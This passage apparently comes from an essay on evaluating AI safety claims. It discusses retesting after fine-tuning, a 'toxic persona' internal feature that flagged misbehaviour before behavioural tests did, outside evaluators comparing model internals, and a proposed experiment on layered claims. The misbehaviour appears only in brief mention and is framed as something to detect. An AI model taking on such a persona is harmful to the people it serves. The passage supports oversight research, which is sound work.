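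The rules for retesting have the least evidence behind them. Nobody knows how much a model can be fine-tuned before such a claim stops being true, and the answer probably depends on the data as well as the amount. The toxic persona feature suggests that an internal check that takes little compute can sometimes reveal a problem before behavioural tests do. Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside evaluators should be able to compare a model's internals before and after training. But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note that the toxic persona case was relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could detect it with an automatic grader, and compared models separated by only brief fine-tuning.

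The layered format is also only a proposal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested. One way to test the format would be to give two groups of reviewers the same behavioural results for a series of model updates, and give only one group a layered claim as well. If the group with the layered claim did not predict more of the later failures, the extra detail would not be worth the effort of producing it.
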